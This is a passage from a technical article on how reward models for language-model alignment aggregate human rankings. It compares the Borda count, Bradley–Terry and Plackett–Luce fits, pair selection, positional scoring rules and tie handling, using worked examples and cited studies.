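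So far, each response has had its own reward. A real reward model computes all the rewards with one function, and the fit can then lose a basic property of the Borda count.

If every rater prefers response A to response B, a direct Borda count never ranks B above A. Any rater who ranks B above a third response must also rank A above it, so A does at least as well as B against every other response. A also wins every direct comparison with B. This is true for any comparison distribution that includes both responses.

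Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward can break this rule. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, which are numbers that describe it. A developer gets such a reward by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. The proof covers a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

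Their construction starts with three responses that have two features each: X at (2, 1), Y at (1, 1) and Z at (0, 0). Suppose three of five raters rank them X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Z, Y, X. X then wins 60% of its comparisons, Y 50% and Z 40%, so the best fit puts Y's reward midway between the other two. X and Y differ only by 1 in the first feature, so the gap between their rewards equals that feature's weight. The gap between Y and Z equals the sum of both weights. Since the two gaps are equal, the second feature's weight must be zero, and the first feature's weight is about 0.27.

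Now add a very close copy of each response. The copy of Z has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. All five raters can prefer this copy to Z: the two in the minority because they dislike the first feature, and the three in the majority because they value the second feature highly. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the fit hardly changes. The reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below Z, against the wishes of every rater. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the original proof uses an incorrect parameter value, but that correcting it saves the result.)

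The unanimous vote has so little influence because Z and its copy have almost the same features, so getting their order wrong barely raises the loss. The disputed pairs differ much more in their features and dominate the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the size of the feature weights to a limited budget. Disagreement among raters keeps the weights small, and the comparisons that are most common or have the largest differences in features determine which features get the weight. For the same reason, Z's reward in this construction is only slightly higher than its copy's, so the reversal would hardly affect later training.

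A more flexible reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on their parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The proofs use two groups of raters who disagree about every pair of responses except one. They add disputed responses until fitting those comparisons leaves the model no flexibility to fit the pair on which everyone agrees. This takes 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy also conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models. The proofs show that each of these polynomials and one-layer networks can fail on some possible dataset, but not that a large network would fail on the comparisons a developer actually collects.

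The same paper finds that better-balanced comparisons can restore unanimity for linear rewards. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length in feature space. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two raters differ, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, even for responses outside the dataset. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before computing the loss. Balancing the directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

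Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur with real rankings. They used data from the Habermas Machine project, in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements on a debate topic. They sampled 500 questions, represented each statement by 768 features, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to all 2,000 statements. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. The second figure is harder to interpret because a Borda count also reverses some majority preferences. But a Borda count would have reversed none of the unanimous pairs, so the 2.24% comes entirely from replacing it with a fitted linear function.

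The researchers' own method, which penalizes reversals directly, also produces a linear reward, but it reversed only 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the majority pairs. The features were therefore sufficient for a linear reward to match nearly all of these preferences, and most of the reversals came from the Bradley–Terry fit. However, these figures are for the statements used in fitting, and a method with 768 adjustable weights can match 2,000 statements closely without doing as well on new ones.

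### When there are too few comparisons

Balanced data require many comparisons. Comparing each of 100 responses with every other takes 4,950, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. With fewer comparisons, a response can win often just because it happened to meet weak opponents. A raw count of wins doesn't correct for this, but the Bradley–Terry fit adjusts for the strength of the opponents, so the two can rank responses differently. The developer therefore has to decide which pairs are most useful for raters to compare.

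In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used a simulation to test several ways of choosing which pairs to compare. They gave each of 100 items a true value and generated noisy comparisons between them, including ties. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values.

One method, called Borda–Copeland, compares every item with every other and counts wins. "Copeland" refers only to this round-robin schedule, not to the Copeland rule, which counts majority contests. The standard method draws pairs at random and fits a Bradley–Terry model. A third, Swiss InfoGain, is modeled on Swiss chess tournaments, where players with similar scores meet in each round. It favors pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, because a rater's answer to those provides the most information.

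In the first test, Borda–Copeland used all 4,950 pairs and reached a correlation of about 0.96. The other methods used about 550 pairs, or about 11 comparisons per item. Counting wins on random pairs did worse than fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs, as expected when opponents differ in strength. Swiss InfoGain did better than both, and it did slightly better than Borda–Copeland while using a ninth as many pairs.

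The second test varied the number of pairs from 500 to 20,000 and averaged the results over 100 runs. Borda–Copeland needed more than 15,000 pairs, about three full round robins, to clearly beat Swiss InfoGain. Bradley–Terry on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to clearly beat Swiss InfoGain and about 20,000 to match Borda–Copeland. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos conclude that Swiss InfoGain saves 83% to 86% of the comparisons. These percentages assume that Swiss InfoGain uses about 2,500 pairs, the upper limit they report for it in this test, rather than the 550 in the first test.

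Borda–Copeland and Bradley–Terry produce the same order on a complete round robin, so Borda–Copeland's advantage mainly shows the benefit of a balanced schedule over random pairs. It is weak evidence about which method scores responses better. Bradley–Terry may also have been at a disadvantage because the fit in the published algorithm stops after 20 small steps, which is probably too early when there are few comparisons.

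A larger limitation is that every simulated item has one true value and the raters differ only by chance. In that setting, the choice of pairs affects how quickly a method finds the right order, but not what the right order is. When raters want different things, the choice of pairs can affect both. This matters for developers who choose pairs adaptively, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does when it uses uncertainty about the rewards to decide which comparisons to collect. They need to consider how their choice of pairs affects the final order, as well as the cost of collecting comparisons.

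In the five-rater example, B gets the highest reward if A and B are compared with each other more than twice as often as each is compared with C. A scheme that concentrates on close contests would tend to produce that imbalance, because A and B are the closest pair. It would use fewer comparisons than a full round robin, but it would give B the highest reward, while a full round robin with the same raters favors A.

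## Changing the points given to each rank

Besides changing which pairs the raters compare, a developer can put B ahead of A by changing how many points each rank earns. A positional rule can give the *m* ranks any points $w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots \geq w_m$, so no rank earns more than the one above it. Adding a constant to all the points, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the order of the totals. With three responses, every positional rule is therefore equivalent to one that gives 1, *s* and 0 points, with *s* between 0 and 1. In the Borda count, *s* is 1/2.

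In the five-rater example, A has two first places and three second places, so it earns 2 + 3*s*. B earns 3 from its first places and nothing from its two last places. C earns 2*s*. A beats B only if *s* is greater than 1/3.

| Rule | *s* | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count first places only | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | B |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 3 | 0.5 | B |
| Borda count | 1/2 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | A |
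| Count all but last places | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | A |

The Pacific island country of Nauru elects its parliament with points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Subtracting 1/3 from each of the first three and dividing by 2/3 turns them into 1, 1/4 and 0. The middle value, 1/4, is below the threshold, so B wins.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings, with colors in place of responses, and calls it counterintuitive that training would favor the color with 7 points over the one that three of the five people like best. A developer who agrees might want to keep the reward model and lower *s* to 1/4, but this is impossible if the reward model learns from ordinary pairwise comparisons.

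### Why pairwise counts allow only equal steps

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and rescaled versions of it are the only positional voting rules a developer could apply knowing only what share of raters prefers each response to each other response.

The Borda count is on the list because each of its points is a pairwise win. Two examples show why no other positional rule is. In the first, one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, so every pair of responses splits one to one. In the second, two different raters rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair again splits one to one, but B is now in the middle instead of A.

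With points 1, *s* and 0, the response in the middle of both rankings earns 2*s*, and the other two earn 1 each. If *s* is less than 1/2, A finishes below B in the first group and above B in the second. If *s* is more than 1/2, A finishes above B in the first group and below B in the second. The two groups have identical pairwise counts, so anyone who has only those counts must give both groups the same result. The points rule does this only when *s* is exactly 1/2, and then all three responses tie.

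The argument extends to longer rankings. If the steps between ranks are not all equal, there are three neighboring ranks where the step from the first to the second differs from the step from the second to the third. If the two raters place A, B and C at those ranks and agree about everything else, the same swap changes the result.

Only one set of rankings fits the five raters' pairwise counts, but with two more raters, different sets of rankings can produce the same counts. If one new rater ranks the responses B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B, then B beats A by 4 to 3.25 under Nauru's points, rescaled to 1, 1/4 and 0. If they instead rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, then A beats B by 3.75 to 3.5. In both cases, three of the seven raters prefer A to B, six prefer A to C and four prefer B to C, so the Borda count gives A 9 points and B 8.

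A larger network or more data would not help, because the pairwise counts do not contain the missing information. (This result applies only to positional rules. Some other rules, such as the Copeland rule, also need only pairwise counts.) To use unequal steps, a developer has to record each response's rank or weight each pair in training according to the ranks. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) calls the second approach weighted breaking. This method "breaks" a ranking into pairs and weights each pair according to the two positions, so that first against fourth can count for more than second against third.

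### How data preparation sets the points

Developers often use such weights without thinking of them as a voting rule. When they turn a ranking into training data, they choose which pairs to include, and leaving a pair out gives it a weight of zero.

The effect is easiest to see in the first step of training, when all responses start with the same reward. The model then gives each response a 50% chance of winning each comparison, so each comparison pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's reward down by the same amount. The total push on a response is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The table shows the push on each rank when a developer uses one ranking of four responses in different ways. The last column rescales the pushes so that last place earns 0.

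| Training data | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Equivalent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Best against each of the rest | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Whole ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 | 11, 9, 6, 0 |

If several raters rank the same responses, the pushes add up, and the first step moves the rewards into the order given by the positional rule in the last column. Training on all pairs gives the Borda count, and training on the best response against the rest gives a count of first places. DPO starts from exactly equal rewards, because the new model and the starting model are still identical. A separate reward model usually starts with small random differences, so the table is only approximately right for it.

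InstructGPT used all the pairs. An earlier OpenAI project used only the raters' first choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four responses at a time and asked for the best, so that a rater who had read the prompt would judge more than two responses to it. Their loss treats the answer as a single choice among four:

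$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

When the rewards are equal, each response has a predicted 1/4 chance of being chosen. The chosen response gets a push of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and each of the others gets −1/4. These pushes are in the same proportions as the table's second row.

A common way to prepare data for DPO is to pair the best response to each prompt with the worst. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had another AI model score them, and kept the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They discarded the two middle responses, except when a tie for the lowest score allowed a second rejected response. Each prompt had only one judge, so there was no disagreement to resolve, but a developer who did the same with several raters would be giving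 second and third place equal points.

Other choices of pair don't correspond to any positional rule. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven responses to each prompt, spread from the lowest reward to the highest, and trains a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. With every pairing except the best response against the worst, the first training step pushes some response up more than a better one, or down more than a worse one.

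A developer may still have good reasons to choose pairs in these ways. *AIR* (2025) compares sets of pairs with similar score gaps but different overall quality. Models trained on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better across benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. This gain comes from choosing prompts with better responses, so it is not evidence about how many points each rank should earn.

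The Plackett–Luce loss uses the whole ranking. It multiplies the chances of the rater's successive choices, where $r_{(t)}$ is the reward of the response in rank *t*:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r_{(t)}}}{e^{r_{(t)}} + e^{r_{(t+1)}} + \dots + e^{r_{(m)}}}$$

With four responses and equal rewards, each available response has a chance of 1/4 in the first choice, 1/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third. A response's push is 1 if the rater ever chooses it, minus its predicted chance in every choice for which it was available:

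- First place: 1 − 1/4 = 3/4
- Second place: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 5/12
- Third place: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/12
- Fourth place: 0 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −13/12

The steps between neighboring ranks, from top to bottom, are therefore 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Moving up from last place adds three times as many points as moving from second to first. With three responses, the steps are 1/2 and 1, which makes *s* equal to 2/3. This favors A in the five-rater example, because no rater ranks it last.

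Researchers still train on whole rankings when an AI does the ranking. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models rank sets of responses, fitted a reward to the rankings, and trained each model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In a design like this, the points given to each rank can matter a great deal, because changing which response scores highest changes the text the model learns from.

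### From the first step to the finished fit

After the first step, the rewards are no longer equal, so surprising outcomes change them more than expected outcomes do. The final rewards can therefore be in a different order from the rewards after the first step.

With all pairs, the order stays the same because the theorem guarantees that the finished fit follows the Borda count. With best against the rest, the order also stays the same if every rater judges the same set of responses. Each fitted reward is then the logarithm of the response's number of first places, plus a constant. For the five raters, this puts B above A by log(3/2), or about 0.41, while C's reward falls without limit because nobody ranks it first.

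Best against worst has no such guarantee. Suppose eight raters rank three responses, and the developer keeps one pair from each ranking.

| Ranking | Raters | Pair kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | A over C |
| B, C, A | 2 | B over A |
| A, C, B | 1 | A over B |
| C, B, A | 1 | C over A |

With only three responses, best against worst pushes the ranks by 1, 0 and −1. These values are equally spaced, so the first training step follows the Borda count. A has five first places and three last places, for a net push of 2. B's net push is 1 and C's is −3. But the kept pairs compare A with B only three times, with B preferred in two, and never compare B with C. The finished fit puts B's reward 0.69 above A's, and A's 1.39 above C's. B gets the highest reward, although five of the eight raters prefer A to B and A wins the Borda count by 10 points to 9. Most of the raters who rank B second rank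 A first, and the training data leaves out their preference for A over B.

In practice, training usually stops somewhere between the first step and the finished fit. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, went through their labels only once to avoid overfitting. The table of points therefore indicates the direction in which training starts, and the finished fit shows where it would end with unlimited time.

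For the five raters, the finished Plackett–Luce fit still puts A first, 0.49 above B, with B 0.80 above C. It differs more clearly from pairwise training for the two raters who rank the responses B, A, C and C, A, B. Pairwise training gives all three responses the same reward, but the Plackett–Luce fit puts A, which is second in both rankings, 0.35 above the others. If both raters rank B second instead, B gets that lead. The Plackett–Luce loss can distinguish these two groups of raters because it uses the full rankings, not just the pairwise counts.

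These differences in order arise because raters want different things. If raters share the same underlying rewards and choose as the Plackett–Luce model describes, most sensible methods agree once there is enough data. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that fitting either the full model or simplified versions of it recovers the true rewards as the number of compared items grows. For complete rankings, *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) finds that splitting them into all pairs, each with equal weight, has error bounds comparable to those for fitting whole rankings. For partial rankings, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) finds that equal weights can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

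Keeping only the best and worst responses distorts the rewards even in this favorable setting. Suppose raters follow the model and choose three responses first 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The true reward of the first response is 0.51 above that of the second. A reward model trained on best-against-worst pairs would learn a gap of 0.85, because a pair counts only when one response is ranked first and the other last. The responses would still be in the right order, but the size of the gap matters because training weighs the reward against a KL penalty.

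### When raters pick only the best

A count of first places is the positional rule most exposed to vote splitting. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how far wrong it can go in an experiment with a reward model. The researchers collected responses to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which usually answered in a short sentence, and GPT-4, which added some background. GPT-4 also acted as the raters. For 70% of the judgments, the researchers told it that it was trying to learn about the question, and it usually picked a GPT-4 response. For the other 30%, they told it that it wanted a concise answer, and it usually picked a GPT-3.5 response.

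Xu and colleagues built two training sets of 800 judgments each. In one, every judgment was a choice between a GPT-3.5 response and a GPT-4 response. In the other, the simulated rater picked the best of four responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. In both sets, about 70% of the picks were GPT-4 responses. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as a reward model on each set, using the same kind of loss as Ziegler and colleagues, and tested each model on 1,000 new pairs.

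The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher and correctly predicted about 70% of the simulated raters' choices. The one trained on sets of four tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher, which a minority of the raters preferred, and it correctly predicted less than half of the choices.

The 70% who wanted background divided their picks among three similar GPT-4 responses, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 response was chosen 30% of the time. Fitting rewards to these shares gives the GPT-3.5 response a reward log(30/23.3), or 0.25, higher than each of the others.

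The loss assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the ratio between two responses' chances of being chosen stays the same no matter which other responses are available. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guess at someone's favorite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely choices, adding "feline" should leave "dog" at one half, but the model gives each of the three words one third.

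Near-duplicates also affect the Borda count, but in this case it would not have put the minority's choice first. If the simulated raters had ranked all four responses, the GPT-3.5 response would have been first in 30% of the rankings and last in 70%, for an average of 0.9 Borda points. Each GPT-4 response would have averaged 1.7. The minority's choice wins only because the raters' opinions of the three responses they didn't pick go unrecorded.

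For the same reason, one remedy that Xu and colleagues suggest would probably not work here. They propose turning each pick from a larger set into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The obvious way is to record the chosen response as beating each of the other three. In 100 judgments, the GPT-3.5 response would then win 90 comparisons, three for each of the 30 times it is picked, and lose 70. It would still have the highest reward, by the same 0.25. When a rater picks one GPT-4 response, the data still don't show that the rater also prefers the other two to the GPT-3.5 response. Fixing the problem requires full rankings or direct comparisons between pairs.

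Xu and colleagues also work out when the failure occurs in a simplified setting with two kinds of response and two kinds of rater, each of whom cares only about getting the right kind. Suppose a language model writes the majority's kind with probability ζ, and raters pick the best of *m* responses. With enough data, the minority's kind gets the higher reward if the majority's share of raters is below

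$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^m}{1 - \zeta^m - (1-\zeta)^m}$$

The majority's kind of response gets the higher reward only if, in sets that contain both kinds, raters pick it more often than a random draw would. A random draw would pick it at a rate equal to its average share of the responses in those sets. In the Oppenheimer experiment, GPT-4 wrote 75% of the options but received only 70% of the picks.

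When raters choose between two responses, *F* is always 1/2, so the kind of response the majority prefers gets the higher reward. With sets of four responses and a model that writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 66%, so a majority of 60% is too small. The threshold rises as the language model gets better at writing what most people want. When the majority was too small in the researchers' simulations, the trained model wrote the minority's kind almost all the time. That extreme result depends partly on their version of the KL penalty, which has less influence as the data grow, but the order of the rewards doesn't depend on the penalty.

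The experiment used one prompt, simulated raters, and sets in which the researchers had arranged the duplication, though they say other prompts gave similar results. It shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is. The risk seems greatest in products that suggest several replies and record which one the person uses. Xu and colleagues give the example of software that drafts messages for customer service agents. These drafts are often similar, and a click records only the agent's first choice.

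### The case for equal steps

Voting theorists have several results that single out the Borda count from the other positional rules. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, list the main ones:

- Smith (1973): it is the only positional rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last.
- Young (1974): it is the only voting rule with four natural properties.
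- Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976): it is the only positional rule that never elects a *Condorcet loser*, a candidate that loses a majority vote against each other candidate.
- Saari (1989, 1990): among positional rules, it gives the fewest inconsistent choices when the set of candidates changes.

Borda argued for his count by showing that the candidate with the most first places can be the Condorcet loser, the one who loses to every other candidate head to head. In his example, eight voters rank three candidates A, B, C; seven rank them B, C, A; and six rank them C, B, A. A has the most first places, but 13 of the 21 voters put A last, so A loses to both B and C. The Borda count gives B 28 points, C 19 and A 16.

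Subtracting each candidate's pairwise losses from its wins shows why the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) calls the result a centered Borda score and notes that it puts the candidates in the same order as the usual points. The centered scores add up to zero, because every win is another candidate's loss. A Condorcet loser loses more than it wins against every opponent, so its score is below zero and some other candidate's must be above zero. For the same reason, a Condorcet winner's score is above zero, so it cannot come last, though it may not win. In the five-rater example, B is the Condorcet winner, but the centered scores are 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C, so A wins.

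Doi and Nakamura reproduce calculations, for 101 voters and three candidates, of how often each rule elects the Condorcet loser when there is one. Counting first places does so 4.7% of the time. The rate falls to 1.3% at *s* = 0.2, 0.1% at *s* = 0.4 and zero at *s* = 0.5 (the Borda count), then rises to 4.5% at *s* = 1. They also prove that for any two different rules, if the first is not the Borda count, some set of rankings makes the first elect the Condorcet loser while the second does not. A rule with *s* = 0.499 can therefore elect the Condorcet loser in cases where one with *s* = 0.01 does not. The average rates are more useful to a developer who trains on thousands of prompts, and they suggest that roughly equal steps give most of the Borda count's protection against electing the Condorcet loser.

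Young's result applies beyond positional rules and rests on four properties. The rule must treat all candidates alike. If two groups of voters would each elect the same candidate, the combined group must elect that candidate too. A single voter must get their first choice. Finally, if every pair of candidates splits the voters evenly, all the candidates must tie. Every positional rule has the first two properties, and those that give first place more points than second also have the third. The last property, called cancellation, forces the steps between ranks to be equal. For example, if one rater ranks the responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, they split evenly on every pair. All three responses must then tie, which requires 2*s* to equal 1.

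Under cancellation, a response that every rater ranks in the middle is as good as one that half the raters rank first and half rank last. A developer might reasonably prefer an assistant that gives everyone a decent answer to one that delights some people and appalls others, and in that case *s* should be above 1/2.

In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) split the assumption into two parts. Under Neutral Reversal, adding two voters with opposite rankings should not change the outcome. Under Preferential Equality, if two voters both rank candidate A immediately above candidate B, swapping A and B in either voter's ranking should have the same effect. With points 1, *s* and 0, moving a response from second place to first adds 1 − *s* to its total, and moving it from third to second adds *s*. These effects are equal only if *s* is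 1/2. For complete rankings, the rules that satisfy both principles are exactly those that depend only on pairwise margins.

With four or more candidates, a rule can satisfy Neutral Reversal without having equal steps. Ding and colleagues give an example in which each voter gives one point to their top candidate and takes one away from their bottom candidate. These are the same weights as in training on the best response against the worst. Opposite rankings cancel out under this rule, but switching the candidates in second and third place has no effect on the scores.

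Which points to use depends on the developer's priorities. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) studies rules in which each step, the difference in points between adjacent ranks, is a fixed multiple of the one before. It finds that the Borda count is the only positional rule that meets two conditions: reversing every ballot reverses the result, and removing a candidate whom everyone ranks first leaves the order of the others unchanged. Within the family of fixed multiples, every rule whose steps stay equal or grow toward the bottom never puts first a candidate whom a majority ranks last. A developer worried about responses that most raters rank last could therefore choose steps that grow toward the bottom, as the Plackett–Luce loss does in its first step.

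Ding and colleagues describe two situations that would justify unequal steps. The developer might know that the gap in value between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and third. Or voters might be sure of their first choice and order the rest at random, so the lower ranks contain little information. The second situation is plausible for tired raters sorting nine responses, but their first choices can be unreliable too. When Ziegler and colleagues each picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired raters 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A developer would need to measure agreement separately at each rank to justify unequal steps on these grounds. InstructGPT's 73% agreement figure covers all comparisons together, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the top of a ranking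 is more reliable than the bottom.

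## Ties and unranked responses

A Borda count spaces ranks equally, but it also needs a rule for scoring two responses that share a rank. Ties are common. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30% to 40% of comparisons ended in a draw in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

Suppose that in the five-rater example, the three raters who put B first see no difference between A and C. The other two still rank the responses A, C, B. On the three tied ballots, A and C share second and third place, which are worth 1 point and 0 points. A developer can give each tied response the average, the higher or the lower of the two values.

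| Points for a tied response | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.5 | 6 | 3.5 | B |
| Higher value | 7 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Lower value | 4 | 6 | 2 | B |

Averaging counts a tied pair as half a win for each response, using the higher value counts it as a full win for both, and using the lower value counts it as a win for neither. For a ballot with this tie, only averaging keeps the total at 3 points. The higher value raises it to 4, and the lower value reduces it to 2.

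### Responses that a rater leaves out

Raters may also rank only some of the responses. If the three raters name only B, the developer can treat A and C as tied for the remaining places and score them with any of the same three conventions.

The *modified Borda count*, described by the voting reformer Peter Emerson, gives 1 point to the last response that a rater lists, 2 to the one above it, and so on. Unlisted responses earn nothing. A ballot that names only B therefore gives B just 1 point, while each full ballot gives A 3 points, C 2 and B 1. A wins with 6 points, B gets 5 and C gets 4.

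This rule rewards voters for listing more candidates. If B's three supporters had each added C in second place, B would have won with 8 points, against 7 for C and 6 for A. The incentive doesn't always work. In Slovenia, which fills two seats in parliament by a rule of this kind, only about 42% of voters list a second choice. The incentive also makes little sense for paid raters, who rank as many responses as their instructions require. A rater told to name only the best response would count for less than one told to rank them all.

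None of these conventions suits a response that the rater never saw. Giving it zero points would penalize it because the developer didn't show it. A Bradley–Terry fit avoids this by using only the comparisons that raters made.

### What a reward model learns from a tie

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda score can include ties if each counts as half a win. The proof that fitted rewards follow the Borda order still works, because it uses only each response's share of wins. In training, the loss on a tied pair becomes

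$$\text{loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(r_j - r_i)$$

This loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. For the five raters, the fitted reward for B is 0.14 higher than for A, and the reward for A is 0.55 higher than for C. The averaged points give the same order.

Many developers drop tied pairs instead, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. With the same five raters, this reverses the top two.

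| Treatment of the three ties | A's record against C | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each side | 3.5 to 1.5 | B ahead of A by 0.14 |
| One win for each side | 5 to 3 | B ahead of A by 0.21 |
| Dropped | 2 to 0 | A ahead of B by 0.05 |

Dropping the ties leaves only the two raters who prefer A to C, so A appears to beat C every time. The other three raters compared the two responses and saw no difference, which makes this guess less reasonable than it would be if they had never compared them.

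With ties dropped, A wins four of its seven comparisons and B wins six of its ten, so B has the better raw record. A still scores higher in the fit because five of its seven comparisons are against B, the stronger of its opponents.

The table's middle row corresponds to Chatbot Arena's method. According to Tang and colleagues, the site updates its ratings for a draw as if each model had both won and lost. In a Bradley–Terry fit, this gives every tie twice the weight of a decisive comparison. The method doesn't reproduce the higher-value convention, which puts A first, because every win for one response in such a fit is also a loss for the other.

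The length of training can also matter. Dropping a tie does not change a response's wins minus its losses, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and −3 for C. The first training step from equal rewards therefore favors B even without the ties, and A moves ahead only later in training.

A developer can also require raters to break ties. If each of the three raters picks between A and C by a coin flip, A gets 4 to 7 points and B still has 6. B then leads half the time, A leads one time in eight, and otherwise they tie. With many more raters in the same proportions, the flips would average out and B would almost certainly lead. But people who see no difference in quality may not choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer response, the reward model learns to reward length.

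### Tiers and best-of-*N* labels

Some projects let raters put several responses in the same tier. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rank five edited versions of an image this way and kept only the pairs that cross tiers. If the experts put image 3 on top, images 1 and 2 in the middle, and images 4 and 5 at the bottom, eight of the ten pairs remain. Image 3 wins four of these, images 1 and 2 win two each and lose one each, and images 4 and 5 lose three each. Averaged Borda points would be 4 for image 3, 2.5 each for images 1 and 2, and 0.5 each for images 4 and 5. They count a tie as half a win and half a loss, so each image's wins minus losses stay the same.

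Luo and colleagues used the resulting 3,072 pairs to test reward models, not to train them. Leaving out ties is also a problem in testing, because a reward model can score two equally good images very differently without losing any accuracy. The ties are also hard to interpret because two experts discussed each set until they agreed. A shared tier may mean that neither saw a difference, or that they preferred different images and compromised.

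A rater who marks only the best of *N* responses leaves the rest unranked. Developers often pair the best response with a random one or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs if all raters share one underlying reward and never tie. In their simplest case, the rejected response is a fresh random draw. If no single response is common, their formula for the fitted reward is approximately

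$$r(y) \approx (N - 1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

where *F*(*y*) is the share of responses that are worse than *y*. When all raters agree, this share is also the Borda score, so the rewards are in Borda order. The spacing, however, depends on *N*. A response better than 90% of the others leads one better than half of them by 1.76 when raters choose among four responses, and by 4.11 when they choose among eight. With the same KL penalty, training on the larger sets would push the model much harder toward the top responses.

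If the rejected response comes from the same set as the best one, the better response wins every comparison, and the gaps between fitted rewards grow without limit. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the rewards are bounded, the fit approaches the simpler case as *N* grows. Larger sets make each comparison more decisive, but they rarely compare mediocre responses with one another. They therefore recommend large sets when labels are scarce and small ones when generating responses is the main cost. Their guarantee about the order depends on agreement among raters.

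### Models in which a tie is a possible outcome

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability. Two extensions do, and both reduce to it when their tie parameter rules ties out. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't detect very small differences, so one response wins only if its lead is large enough to notice:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \log \nu)$$

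The probability of a tie is 1 minus the sum of the two sides' probabilities of winning. A larger ν makes ties more likely, and when ν = 1 they cannot occur.

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the ratio between the two sides' chances of winning the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of those two chances:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu\, e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}$$

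In Davidson's model, setting ν to 0 rules out ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets ν to 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and to 1 in Davidson's, so that two equally good responses tie half the time in both.

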